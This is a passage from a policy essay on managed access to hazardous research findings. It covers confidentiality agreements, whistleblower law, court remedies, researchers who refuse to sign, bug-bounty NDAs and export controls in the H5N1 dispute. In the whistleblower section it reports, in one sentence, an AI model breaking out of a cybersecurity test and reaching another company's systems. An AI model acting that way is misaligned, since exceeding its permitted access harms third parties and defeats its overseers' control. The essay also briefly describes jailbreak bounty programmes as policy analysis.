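Suppose a custodian tells a scientist in January about a flaw she would have found herself in June. Under the rule, she stays silent until June and is then as free as if the custodian had never told her. The advantage is that the disclosure doesn't let her publish any earlier, and she doesn't give up any of her own work.

However, nobody can observe what would have happened in June if she hadn't been told. Her own estimate is likely to be too early, since she wants to publish and people readily believe they were about to discover something. According to the post's footnote, knowing the secret may also steer her research without her noticing, so that she derives the result again and sincerely believes she did so independently. Even if she already knew a fact, being told that it is dangerous may draw her attention to it. The commenter who proposed the one-week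 version admitted that it was unclear how well such considerations would work in practice.

The rule might also release an expert within a week but bind a beginner for years, though publication by either would do the same harm. Custodians prefer experts, so the people they admit would tend to have the shortest obligations.

A written agreement could use a cruder version. The custodian would estimate the date by which a capable outside group could make the discovery, give that date to every signatory, and extend it only after a review. Disputes would then be about one published estimate instead of what each person would have discovered without access. For laboratories that can't wait, the agreement could accept discoveries by a team that never had access to the files or to colleagues who had read them. Large companies and universities could keep such a team separate, but someone working alone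 could not.

### Disclosure ordered by law

A court may also require a signatory to hand over restricted material. Data covered by the NIH agreement are unusually well protected against this, because an American statute, the Public Health Service Act, protects them as well. Recipients may not disclose identifiable, sensitive information about a participant in any civil, criminal, administrative or legislative proceeding unless the participant consents. They may still make reports that other laws require, such as notifying a health department of a communicable disease.

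A private custodian's contract can't excuse a signatory from obeying a court. Without an exception for court orders, a signatory who received one would have to break either the promise or the law. Agreements therefore usually permit the disclosure but regulate how it happens. The signatory must tell the custodian at once, if the law allows it, so that the custodian can contest the order. The signatory must then disclose only what the order covers and ask the court to keep it sealed.

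### Reports of wrongdoing and danger

A signatory might learn from the restricted screening results that a DNA company still uses software with the original flaw. A strict promise of secrecy would prevent them from telling a regulator why this was dangerous. Legislators have faced a similar problem with AI companies, where employees who see a danger have usually signed confidentiality agreements.

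California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars companies that develop the most powerful AI models from making or enforcing contracts that prevent certain employees from reporting a danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone within the company who supervises the employee or can deal with the problem, but not to journalists.

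The California Legislature set a high threshold for a catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage. It must also take one of a few forms, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the threshold implies a danger to 49 people isn't serious enough to report. Employees also have to estimate harms that nobody has yet seen, and they may well say nothing because they could be wrong.

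The law protects warnings about catastrophic risk only when they come from employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious incidents. All employees keep an older right to report violations of law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower provisions among the changes to the bill. This matters because AI companies often rely on contractors to test their models for danger, as LawAI notes. State officials can fine a company up to $10,000 for breaking the whistleblower rules, which is trivial for a firm with revenue above $500 million, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost it more.

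American federal law has a larger gap. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain that the general whistleblower statute protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" only when they come from government employees. Laws covering private companies usually protect only reports of particular kinds of illegal conduct. They give the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government.

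The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the broader standard to AI companies. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from the office of Senator Chris Coons, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed restrictive NDAs for discouraging employees from approaching the government. The bill was still pending in November 2026, after an attempt to pass it quickly in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Legal 500 says the bill would cover independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues attribute that coverage to a version proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

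Some states have gone further than Congress. New York protects reports of danger as well as illegality, and its attorney general has opened a confidential portal for AI workers, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Connecticut has also adopted whistleblower protections, according to *United States*, Tam's survey of the new AI laws.

British law already overrides some of these promises. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in a worker's agreement with an employer that would stop a protected disclosure. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show a failure such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. A dispute at Google DeepMind in autumn 2026 showed the limits of relying on such a rule. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime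 Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes contracts that forbade British staff for life from criticising the company. Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had resigned, said his agreement made no exception for protected disclosures.

One employee doubted that the post-employment ban was enforceable but expected it to frighten colleagues anyway. In late October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who left. The company then removed the ban for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. Few employees will risk their careers by relying on a statute that their contract doesn't mention, so an agreement should state the exception itself.

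Reform in Britain may widen the exception, but so far only for other groups. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised that victims of crime and workplace harassment would be free to speak to anyone despite an NDA. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, called for the change to cover past agreements and for protection for people inside AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report.

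These laws have a more basic limitation for managed access because they cover only people who work for the organisation they report on. A virologist who signs an agreement with a custodian in another country is not its employee or contractor, so neither SB 53 nor section 43J would protect her. The custodian therefore has to write the protection into its agreement.

California's list of permitted recipients is a good model for that clause. Signatories could take the full details to named health and security authorities without asking the custodian, so that the warning reached someone able to act and the sequences stayed out of public view. They would also need recourse if the authorities did nothing. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the federal bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.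 But fully disclosing an information hazard could cause the harm that the whistleblower fears. An agreement could instead allow the signatory to say publicly that a danger exists and to name those who have ignored it, while withholding the sequences or the code.

### What a court can do after a breach

When someone breaks a contract, courts normally award the other side enough money to leave it as well off as if the promise had been kept. This remedy works badly for secrets, because money can't make a published toxin sequence private again, and no one can tell how much harm the publication has done until somebody uses the sequence.

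A custodian that learns of a planned release can ask for an injunction, a court order forbidding it. This is the most useful remedy, but it depends on advance warning. Snepp misled CIA officials into thinking he would submit his book on the agency's activities in South Vietnam for review, then published it without doing so. The government sued only over his failure to submit the book, and conceded for the purposes of the case that it contained no classified information.

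The trial court ordered Snepp to submit future writings and gave the government his profits from the book. An appeals court kept the order but reversed the seizure of profits. It allowed the government nominal damages, plus punitive damages if it could prove misconduct that deserved them. In February 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court restored the original judgment by six votes to three. It imposed a constructive trust, which treats the profits as property that the wrongdoer holds for someone else. Snepp had already received about $60,000 in advances.

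The majority reasoned that nobody could measure the harm and that nominal damages would deter no one. To win punitive damages, the government might have had to reveal in court some of the secrets it was protecting. Taking the profits avoided this because the government only had to prove that Snepp had skipped the review. The justices rejected his argument that the agreement was a prior restraint, a government or court order forbidding publication in advance. They held that he had signed voluntarily and that the agreement was a reasonable way to protect intelligence sources.

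Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, thought the remedy had no basis in statute, contract or common law. He argued that the agreement existed to protect secrets and that the book had revealed none. This is a strong objection to taking all the earnings from a book that the agency might have had no grounds to censor. The majority answered that an agent who trusts his own judgment may expose a source without realising it. That seems reasonable for someone with years of access to secret files, but a scientist who has read one restricted dataset would be much less likely to give something away by accident.

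The Snepp ruling gives custodians a useful idea but uncertain legal support. The majority relied on the CIA director's statutory duty to protect sources and on the "position of trust" that Snepp acknowledged in the first sentence of his agreement. It refused to apply the ordinary law of private employment. A nonprofit could copy that sentence, but a court might not treat a stranger who downloaded a file as it would an intelligence officer. The remedy also depends on the signatory making a profit, so it would take nothing from someone who posts a toxin's sequence online for free.

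Private custodians, too, might have to show a court the restricted method and explain why it is dangerous in order to prove that a signatory leaked it. If the agreement requires notice and prior review, the custodian could sue over the missing review instead, which is easier to prove because it doesn't require discussing the biology.

### Penalties that need no court

Most custodians would rely on penalties they can impose themselves. NIH can end an agreement at any time and suspend the user's access to all the controlled data it holds. It can also investigate, and repeated violations can lead to measures against the institution as well as the researcher. These penalties are a serious threat to a medical school with many projects that depend on NIH data. Losing access to IBBIS would matter little to somebody who needed only one file from it and already had that file. Custodians could make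 exclusion a stronger deterrent by honouring one another's bans, though they would need to give users a fair way to contest accusations.

Reputation also helps with enforcement, particularly in a small field. NIH publishes the names and institutions of its users with a summary of their research, so colleagues know who has the data. A similar list for dangerous material would help thieves choose whose computers to attack. A custodian could keep the full list private but tell each institution which of its employees had signed, so the institution would still have a reason to supervise them.

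A non-disclosure agreement binds only people who have agreed to it. If a signatory sends a file to a friend, the custodian has a contract claim against the signatory, but the friend has broken no agreement, and neither has anyone who later downloads the file. NIH tries to prevent this by requiring collaborators at other institutions to apply separately and by making a researcher's staff subject to the same terms. These rules limit the number of people who have access without being bound by the contract, but they can't help once the material is public.

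### When the signatory is in another country

A custodian in Geneva could win a judgment against a signatory abroad and still need a court in the signatory's country to enforce it. The agreement can specify which law applies and where to sue, but it doesn't give the chosen court power over people or property elsewhere, so the custodian may have to rely on whoever can act quickly.

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health records, genome sequences and scans from 500,000 volunteers. In April 2026, three listings on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba offered its data for sale. Three academic institutions in China had downloaded the data legitimately, according to The Straits Times' *‘Unacceptable abuse’: UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale*. Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, called it "a clear breach of the contract they signed", according to Financial Express' *Medical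 data of half a million British volunteers put up for sale*.

Alibaba got the listings removed with help from Chinese officials, rather than through the contract, before anyone bought the data. Biobank cut off the three institutions and referred the case to Britain's data protection regulator. It also took its research platform offline, so researchers around the world who had kept their promises lost access too. The platform was still waiting for official approval to reopen in November, about half a year later, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

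Until late 2024 Biobank let approved researchers download data to their own computers, though security experts had warned for years that it would lose control of the copies. It now plans an automated "airlock" to check what leaves its platform, and Caixin reports that it will vet applicants more strictly and monitor them for violations. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue from the case that custodians put too much trust in the review before access and should continue to supervise users afterwards, with audit logs and institutions accountable for what happens to the data.

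Biobank had some time to act because a seller who wanted money had to advertise. A signatory who wanted to spread a dangerous sequence could post it free on several sites at once, and the custodian might learn of it only after strangers had made copies.

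## What happens when someone refuses to sign

Suppose IBBIS approves the programmer in Kampala, but she declines to sign the agreement. She doesn't get the sequences, but she hasn't promised to keep anything secret. She can make her own variants with public tools, test her program on them and publish the results. Under Reagan's Directive 189, American researchers generally keep this freedom even when the government funds their work, unless it classifies the results.

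Computer crime and export laws still apply to someone who refuses to sign. Refusing before seeing any of the material is safest, because nobody can then claim that the person's later work came from it.

Researchers sometimes discover the same dangerous result independently. In 2011, groups in Wisconsin and Rotterdam, working separately and by different methods, both found genetic changes that let the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. If one group had finished first and offered the other its results under an NDA, the other would have had good reason to refuse.

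People refuse mainly because they fear losing the right to publish their own later findings, their university forbids restricted research, they distrust the custodian, or they object to secrecy on principle. Software security has the best-documented refusals, because technology companies often ask outside researchers to sign.

### Fear of losing one's own findings

In July 2020 Apple offered approved researchers a special iPhone that let them inspect parts of the system hidden on ordinary phones. This resembled managed access, since Apple checked applicants and set conditions for access they could not easily get elsewhere. Anyone who used the phone to find a flaw had to report it to Apple and could not discuss it until a date Apple chose, usually the day it released the fix. According to MacRumors' *Apple Launches Security Research Device Program* (2020), researchers had no duty to report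 a flaw if they hadn't used the phone for any part of the work.

That exception didn't reassure the blogger Michael Tsai, who warned in *Apple Security Research Device Program* (2020) that "you can't prove you did it on your own", so everything a participant discovered would in effect fall under Apple's rules. He also noted that Apple had set itself no deadline for fixing a flaw and could keep a researcher quiet by never fixing it.

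Cimpanu (2020) reported for ZDNet that several of the best-known iPhone researchers would not apply. They included Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, which normally publishes after 90 days. The team's head, Ben Hawkes, said it would keep studying Apple's products without the phone, according to CyberScoop's *Apple’s long-awaited security device research program makes its debut*. But Patrick Wardle, a researcher at the security company Jamf, told Threatpost that the programme was a good step despite its legal restraints.

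The programme still exists, and Apple now requires participants to report any flaw they use the phone to "find, test, validate, verify, or confirm". A researcher who discovers a flaw alone and then checks it on Apple's phone must therefore report it.

### When refusing pays

The researchers most likely to refuse for this reason are those who expect to gain more from being free to publish than from access. Let *A* be the value of access to a researcher, *F* the value of being free to publish the result, and *q* the chance that she would find the result alone. If the agreement has no exception for independent discovery, signing gives her *A* but ends her right to publish. Refusing is worth *qF* on average, so she does better to refuse when *qF* is greater than *A*.

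If the agreement has an exception and she could prove her independence half the time, signing is worth *A* + 0.5*qF*, so refusing is better only when 0.5*qF* is greater than *A*. The table uses *A* = 3 and *F* = 10.

| Chance of finding the result alone | Value of refusing | Value of signing with no exception | Value of signing if she can prove independence half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
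| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

Without the exception, a researcher is better off refusing to sign if her chance of finding the result is above 30%. The exception raises that threshold to 60%. A researcher with a 10% chance therefore signs either agreement, one with a 50% chance signs only the agreement with the exception, and one with an 80% chance refuses both.

The quality of the proof matters as much as the wording of the exception. With these values, even someone certain to find the result would sign if she could prove more than 70% of the time that she found it independently. If Tsai is right that nobody can prove this, the exception doesn't help and the third column applies again. A custodian that wants experts to sign should therefore help them keep dated records of their work.

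Such disputes are hard for outsiders to settle. Intel had not told the makers of the OpenBSD operating system about a processor flaw, and in 2018 the programmer Bryan Cantrill said they had learned of it through a leak. A reply reproduced in Firmware Security's *On Intel not talking to OpenBSD about recent FPU vuln* (2018) called that claim a fiction.

The calculation assumes that the promise lasts forever, that reading the files doesn't change the researcher's own work, that no rival publishes first and that lawyers cost nothing. It also counts only her interests, so it doesn't show whether publication would benefit the public.

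The most doubtful assumption is that access is worth the same to everyone. A person who would probably have found the result anyway gains less from being told. If access is worth 3 only when she would otherwise have failed, its average value to someone with a 50% chance of finding the result herself is 1.5. She would then refuse to sign even with the exception, because 0.5*qF* is 2.5, which is more than access is worth to her. On this version, custodians will struggle to recruit the experts who could contribute most.

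Signing can also give a researcher more than the file. In *Disclosure under NDA*, Bassill describes signing an agreement that gave him a company's source code and conversations with its engineers. He thought the resulting advisory was much better than anything he could have written from outside. But his case depended on eventual publication, which an agreement about toxins might never allow.

### Universities that restrict secret research

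Sometimes a researcher is willing to sign but their employer refuses. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969) prohibits research programmes that require secrecy, with some stated exceptions. Northeastern University's *Policy on Openness In Research* lists "required external approval of research results before publication" as an unacceptable restriction. This would rule out giving a custodian a veto over a paper, even if the veto covered only dangerous details.

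Universities do accept short publication delays. WashU's *Open Research and Free Dissemination of Ideas and Information* normally allows a project's funder up to 90 days to review and comment on a manuscript. Stanford has the same limit but also requires that, at the start of the project, there be no grounds to expect the funder to try to suppress the paper or impose substantive changes. A 60-day check for restricted details would meet the time limit but could still fail Stanford's additional requirement, because the custodian wants the check so that it can remove material.

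These rules were written mainly for sponsors, but they also affect academics who ask for data. In the blog post *Data use agreements, and university research policies regarding restrictions on publication* (2021), a Stanford academic describes declining more than one offer of data that year because the terms conflicted with university policy. The post quotes a study in *Science* by Michelle Mello and colleagues, which found that disputes over publication rights were less common than disputes over privacy or liability, but serious when they occurred. Negotiators at 13 of 48 universities had abandoned a negotiation over indemnification, a promise to pay for harm to the other side. A custodian of dangerous findings who asks for indemnification should expect difficulty, since few universities would agree to pay for the misuse of a toxin.

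Mello later told Times Higher Education that many companies insist on a right to withhold findings, which academics generally can't accept. Times Higher Education's *Academics frustrated by delays in releasing research data* reports that some researchers have had to cancel projects after negotiations over data stalled. Universities have also given up money over other restrictions. Berkeley refused money from the Army Corps of Engineers when the Corps wanted a list of every foreign national on a project, according to CAUT's *U.S. Seeks to Control Research*.

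Few of these policies are absolute, though. Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014) recognises that some valuable work comes with legal or funding conditions that contradict its principles. MIT's *In the Public Interest* (2002) reports that the institute required the provost's advance approval for restrictions on publication or access.

Indiana University's *Research Funding Imposing Restrictions on Publication* gives the clearest tests for granting an exception. The university presumes against one if the restriction serves one company's commercial interests without public value, affects much of the work of graduate students or junior faculty, or closes off a substantial area of inquiry. A dean must approve any exception in writing, with a plan for managing it. An agreement over toxin sequences has an obvious public purpose, so a professor could probably get an exception.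 A doctoral student whose whole thesis depended on the sequences probably couldn't, and perhaps shouldn't seek one.

Because of university policies, applicants who easily pass the affiliation check may take longer to sign than those who struggle with it. A virologist at Stanford may need months of negotiation before she can sign, while the programmer in Kampala can sign the same afternoon she passes the check.

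### Distrust and the price of silence

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw in software. An NDA attached to a bounty works differently from one that controls access, because the finder already has the dangerous information and the company is paying for silence. In the calculation, *q* is 1 and *A* is the bounty, so the finder does better by refusing whenever the freedom to publish is worth more to them than the money.

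On 26 March 2019 Jonathan Leitschuh, a software engineer, told the video-calling company Zoom that any website could connect a Mac user to a call with the camera on, and that he would publish the flaw in 90 days. The next day he declined a bounty because its terms would have kept him silent even after a fix, according to his timeline. *Assessing a Zoom Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Houshmand, 2020) reproduces that timeline for a university ethics course. Zoom took ten days to confirm the flaw and eleven weeks to hold the first proper meeting about fixing it. By the deadline it had made only the quick fix he had suggested at the start. That fix failed in early July, and he published on 8 July.

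Zoom called the NDA standard practice and rated the camera problem a low risk, according to CyberScoop's *Zoom flaw could enable hackers to activate Mac webcams without permission*. After criticism, it announced the next day that it would remove a hidden web server that stayed on people's computers after they uninstalled the program. That is good evidence for Leitschuh's decision not to sign. If he had signed, the company that considered the risk low would also have decided whether anyone else could assess it. Refusing wasn't reckless either, since he had kept quiet for more than three months without a contract.

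Kevin Finisterre's 2017 dispute with the drone maker DJI is harder to judge. While he was negotiating over its bounty agreement, DJI's legal department sent him a letter warning that he might face charges under an American computer crime law. SecurityWeek's *Drone Maker DJI, Researcher Quarrel Over Bug Bounty Program* reports that his lawyers called the agreement "extremely risky", and that he walked away and published his findings along with some of the correspondence. DJI told The Next Web (2017) that the letter was a draft about his unauthorised use of data from its server, and that he had rejected standard terms after weeks of negotiation in good faith. Both sides agree that he ended the talks. Whatever DJI intended, the legal threat gave him little reason to trust its promises.

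A diving instructor and engineer had a similar experience in 2025, when he found that an insurer gave its customers' accounts consecutive numbers and the same default password, which exposed details including children's home addresses. The insurer's lawyers wanted him to sign a declaration by the end of the day, promising to keep the matter confidential, including the declaration itself. According to *I found a Vulnerability. They found a Lawyer* (Dixken, 2026), he offered instead to confirm in writing that he had deleted the data, and the lawyers responded by citing Maltese criminal law. He published his account once the flaw was fixed, without naming the insurer. He was willing to make the promise that protected customers but not the one that mainly protected the insurer's reputation, and a reasonable custodian would have accepted his offer.

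A researcher who refuses to sign can also lose legal protection. Many bounty programmes include a "safe harbour", a public promise not to sue or seek the prosecution of someone who reports a flaw in good faith. *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* (Schneier, 2020) quotes at length an investigation by the magazine CSO, which describes companies using that promise to enforce silence. Leitschuh told the magazine that he felt they were "trying to buy researcher silence". In *Everything Old Is New Again*, the lawyer Kendra Albert argues that companies can't always enforce these terms, and wants the platforms that run bounties to ban non-disclosure agreements.

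AI companies have adopted similar terms for biological risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) that got the model to answer five biological safety questions. Its NDA covered every prompt, response, finding and communication. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that participants in Anthropic's programme may not reveal even repaired flaws without the company's consent. They suspect that capable testers are staying away, though their direct evidence is an online comment that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

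Anthropic also has a programme for jailbreaks that produce help with cyberattacks. It requires no NDA and lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure on the company. Part of the difference also has a better justification, because a weapon recipe remains dangerous even after the model that produced it is repaired. This justifies keeping the recipe secret permanently, but it hardly justifies hiding the fact that a tester obtained one.

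### Objections on principle

Some people would refuse to sign even if they trusted the custodian. The makers of grsecurity, a set of security improvements for the Linux operating system, decline all embargoes "as a matter of principle", including those on flaws that others report to them. *Embargoes handling*, on isopenbsdsecu.re, quotes their statement that embargoes hide how quickly suppliers respond and how good their engineers are. Schneier (2025) defends openness on more practical grounds in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, arguing that companies cooperate with private reporting only while researchers can still threaten to publish everything.

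Both arguments are strongest when publication leads to a repair. They apply fairly well to DNA screening software, where customers might like to know which companies were slow to install the patch. They apply poorly to the toxin sequences, because a supplier can't fix the human body's vulnerability to toxins. But someone who sincerely holds the principle will refuse to sign no matter what the custodian offers, so the custodian has to decide what else to do.

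### What the custodian can offer instead

| Response | What the person who refused receives | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Nothing | The custodian loses their help and any say in what they publish |
| Redacted version | A reduced account, free of conditions | Staff must prepare it on the assumption that everyone will read it, and it may omit what a defender needs |
| Negotiated terms | The full material under a revised agreement | Lawyers' time, and signatories with unequal duties |
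| Supervised reading | A look at the material, but no copy | A secure room or computer and someone to watch; the reader still remembers what they saw |
| Trusted intermediary | Conclusions only | The intermediary's time, and the recipient can't check its work |

Excluding people who refuse to sign is easy and often right, particularly when they object on principle. But an excluded expert may later find the result without knowing which details the custodian considers dangerous. The custodian could invite such people to send it their manuscripts before publication, without requiring them to take its advice, as the NSA did with cryptographers.

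Negotiation suits universities, and people who fear for their own findings, because they usually object to particular clauses. Universities already have staff for this. *Data Use Agreements*, from the University of California at Santa Barbara, says that the university's contracts office will ask a data provider to revise problematic terms. To avoid different terms for every signatory, the custodian could publish each change it accepts and offer it to everyone.

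Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose terms that would answer many complaints about bounties. The NDA would cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after the company fixed the flaw or a set period passed. They could also report the flaw to governments and to any other company whose models shared it. Zoom's programme came up for revision in 2020, when its consultants at Luta Security asked researchers for their views on the NDA, the payments and the submission form.

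Supervised reading stops someone from copying a long sequence, and it helps a university that doesn't want responsibility for storing the files. But a person who has promised nothing can still publish any idea simple enough to remember. The custodian would still need a short promise covering those ideas, which would revive the disagreement over signing.

An intermediary can deal with distrust better. Leitschuh advised others who found flaws in Zoom to report them through the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers, gives companies 120 days to fix the flaws and lets the finder publish. For restricted biology, an independent laboratory could sign the agreement, test the programmer's software in the custodian's place and report only a percentage, so that she learns whether it works without promising anything.

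Even a bare percentage can reveal what the collection contains. If she submitted a program that flagged a single sequence, any result above zero would show that the sequence was in the collection. The laboratory could limit the number of tests and round its answers, but she would then learn less about how to improve her program. She would also have to trust the laboratory's competence, since she couldn't inspect the variants that it said her program had missed.

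### Whether refusal is evidence of bad intent

A refusal to sign gives a custodian reason to suspect planned misuse only if attackers refuse more often than honest people do. An attacker who wants the files has good reason to sign, because someone planning a poisoning won't worry much about breach of contract. An honest person expects to keep the promise, so she cares about its terms and may refuse because of them.

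Suppose 1,000 people pass the checks and ten of them are attackers. If one attacker and 198 of the 990 honest applicants refuse to sign, attackers make up about 0.5% of those who refuse and 1.1% of those who sign. These numbers are invented, and the result would reverse if attackers were more likely than honest applicants to refuse, perhaps because signing put their names on a list. But the documented cases don't support suspicion of people who refuse. Project Zero kept looking for flaws in Apple's products, and Leitschuh and the diving instructor both gave the companies time for repairs before publishing.

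Credentials don't settle who should get access either. After the bird flu dispute, some people proposed showing the withheld details only to "responsible scientists". The Federation of American Scientists' *Dual Use Research* asked who would choose these scientists, and doubted that a celebrated professor with a clean record was necessarily more trustworthy than an unknown researcher with a minor conviction.

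People without bad intent can still do harm. In May 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published unpatched flaws in Microsoft Windows after what the researcher called a failed attempt to report them privately. Criminals could use the flaws whatever the researcher's motive. Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, uses the dispute to warn companies against confusing disclosure with crime. When someone refuses to sign, a custodian therefore has good reason to ask what they intend to publish, provided it doesn't count the refusal itself against them if they apply again.

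## How restricted sharing can trigger export and public-records law

Even when everyone is willing to sign a non-disclosure agreement, the law may prohibit a custodian from sending the files. The American government faced this problem in 2012, when it tried to arrange restricted access to two papers on H5N1 bird flu.

H5N1 spreads easily among birds but rarely between people. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service, though mild infections may have gone uncounted. In 2011 Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam showed that the virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had funded both groups but learned of their findings only when the manuscripts reached the journals. Kawaoka had submitted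 his manuscript to *Nature* in Britain and Fouchier his to *Science* in the United States, so both papers had to cross a border before publication.

### A plan that depended on a system nobody had built

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed the manuscripts that autumn. In December it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agreed and promised a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need for them. HHS couldn't compel the journals to do anything. Butler reports in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that both journals agreed in principle to redact the papers if the government set up the promised system.

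In February 2012 the WHO invited 22 people, mostly flu researchers, to Geneva to consider what to do about the two papers. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security. In their report, reproduced in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they asked who would control access, what criteria applicants would have to meet and whether the details could stay confidential. They concluded that nobody could set up a system for restricted access quickly, because national and international law was too complex. Some added that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details anyway, because the methods weren't new. The participants called redaction "not viable" for these two papers but accepted that other findings might need restricted sharing one day.

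The WHO described this as a consensus. But CIDRAP (2012), an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that Paul Keim, the biosecurity board's chairman, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded the research, both disagreed with publishing in full. Critics complained that a meeting of flu virologists was bound to favour publication. They had a point about the guest list, but American officials soon came to share the virologists' practical objection.

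When HHS called the board back in late March, the NIH director told members that, according to his lawyers, they had no authority to redact manuscripts. Board member Michael Imperiale, who later wrote the proposal for managed access with fellow member David Relman, told NPR that officials had also said "various legal and security impediments" ruled out sharing with only some people. The board therefore had to choose between full publication and none, according to *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo*, the NPR report as carried by the public radio station WRVO.

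The board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority reasoned that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm, that the findings could improve surveillance of the virus, and that secrecy could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would be directly useful to an attacker and that existing surveillance was too weak to make much use of its findings.

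The board didn't rank its reasons, so it is unclear how many members would have continued to support redaction if a sharing system had been possible. Export law was one obstacle among several, and the researchers had also supplied new data and clarified their results. But all 18 voting members, including those who favoured publication, agreed that the country needed a way to give sensitive findings to selected people.

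The government did not build one for these papers. A new charter in April 2012 removed the board's power to review specific experiments. A policy issued in March still allowed funding agencies to ask researchers to redact a paper voluntarily. A White House official told the National Academies that no agency had reported doing so by June 2017.

### How a promise of secrecy can create a need for a licence

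Export controls require a licence before certain goods or technical information leave a country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's list of controlled items includes dozens of microbes and related technology. Breaking the rules can lead to a fine or prison. The State Department runs separate rules for weapons, including pathogens that someone has effectively turned into weapons.

Most academic biology is exempt from the Commerce Department's export controls because it counts as fundamental research, the openly shared work that Directive 189 sought to protect. According to the Congressional Research Service, the research must also be free of review before publication, except to protect patents or a company's proprietary information.

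The exemption therefore depends on researchers being free to publish, however dangerous their results. Researchers who agree to limit who sees their results may lose the exemption, even if they agree voluntarily and for good reasons. In the bird flu case, both teams had reluctantly accepted the board's first recommendation. While publication was on hold, American and Dutch export controls began to apply, and the scientists could no longer freely discuss the details with colleagues overseas.

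Export controls can also apply to a conversation within one laboratory. Under American law, giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the rules treat like any other export. If a laboratory in Wisconsin agreed to keep technical information about a listed virus secret, and lost the exemption as a result, a researcher there who shared that information with a foreign colleague could be making an export.

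| What happens to the information | Position under the Commerce Department's rules |
|---|---|
| An American colleague reads it in Wisconsin | No export takes place |
| A Dutch colleague reads it in the same room | A deemed export, which may need a licence |
| The laboratory emails it to a custodian in Geneva | An export, which may need a licence |
| The custodian sends it on to a scientist in Kampala | A transfer between foreign countries, which the rules can also cover |
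| The laboratory drops the restriction and publishes everything | The controls can end, whatever the information is |

The last row of this table is hard to defend as security policy, because a scientist may need a licence to show a dangerous finding to one trusted foreign expert but not to publish it. Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, lawyers who advised the National Academies in 2017, pointed out that the sensitivity of information doesn't determine whether the controls apply. They warned that stricter rules might make matters worse by encouraging researchers to avoid security reviews and rely on the exemptions for published work.

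Research that loses the exemption can still be shared legally if governments grant licences. Foreign experts at the board's March meeting read the revised papers after the American and Dutch governments issued special export licences. They read paper copies and had to return them. This worked for one meeting, but a worldwide network of flu laboratories would have needed licences for many people in many countries, and new ones as staff changed.

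A custodian's own safeguards can cause the same problem. If it checks a signatory's manuscripts for restricted details, as it probably should, the signatory's new research may no longer be free of review before publication. The Commerce Department's rules allow review by co-authors, other researchers and conference organisers. A committee that only gave advice might also qualify, but one with the power to remove material would be less likely to, because the author would no longer be free to publish. Universities similarly fear that government reviews could expose a whole project to export controls and the university to penalties.

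### The Dutch government's claim over a paper meant for everyone

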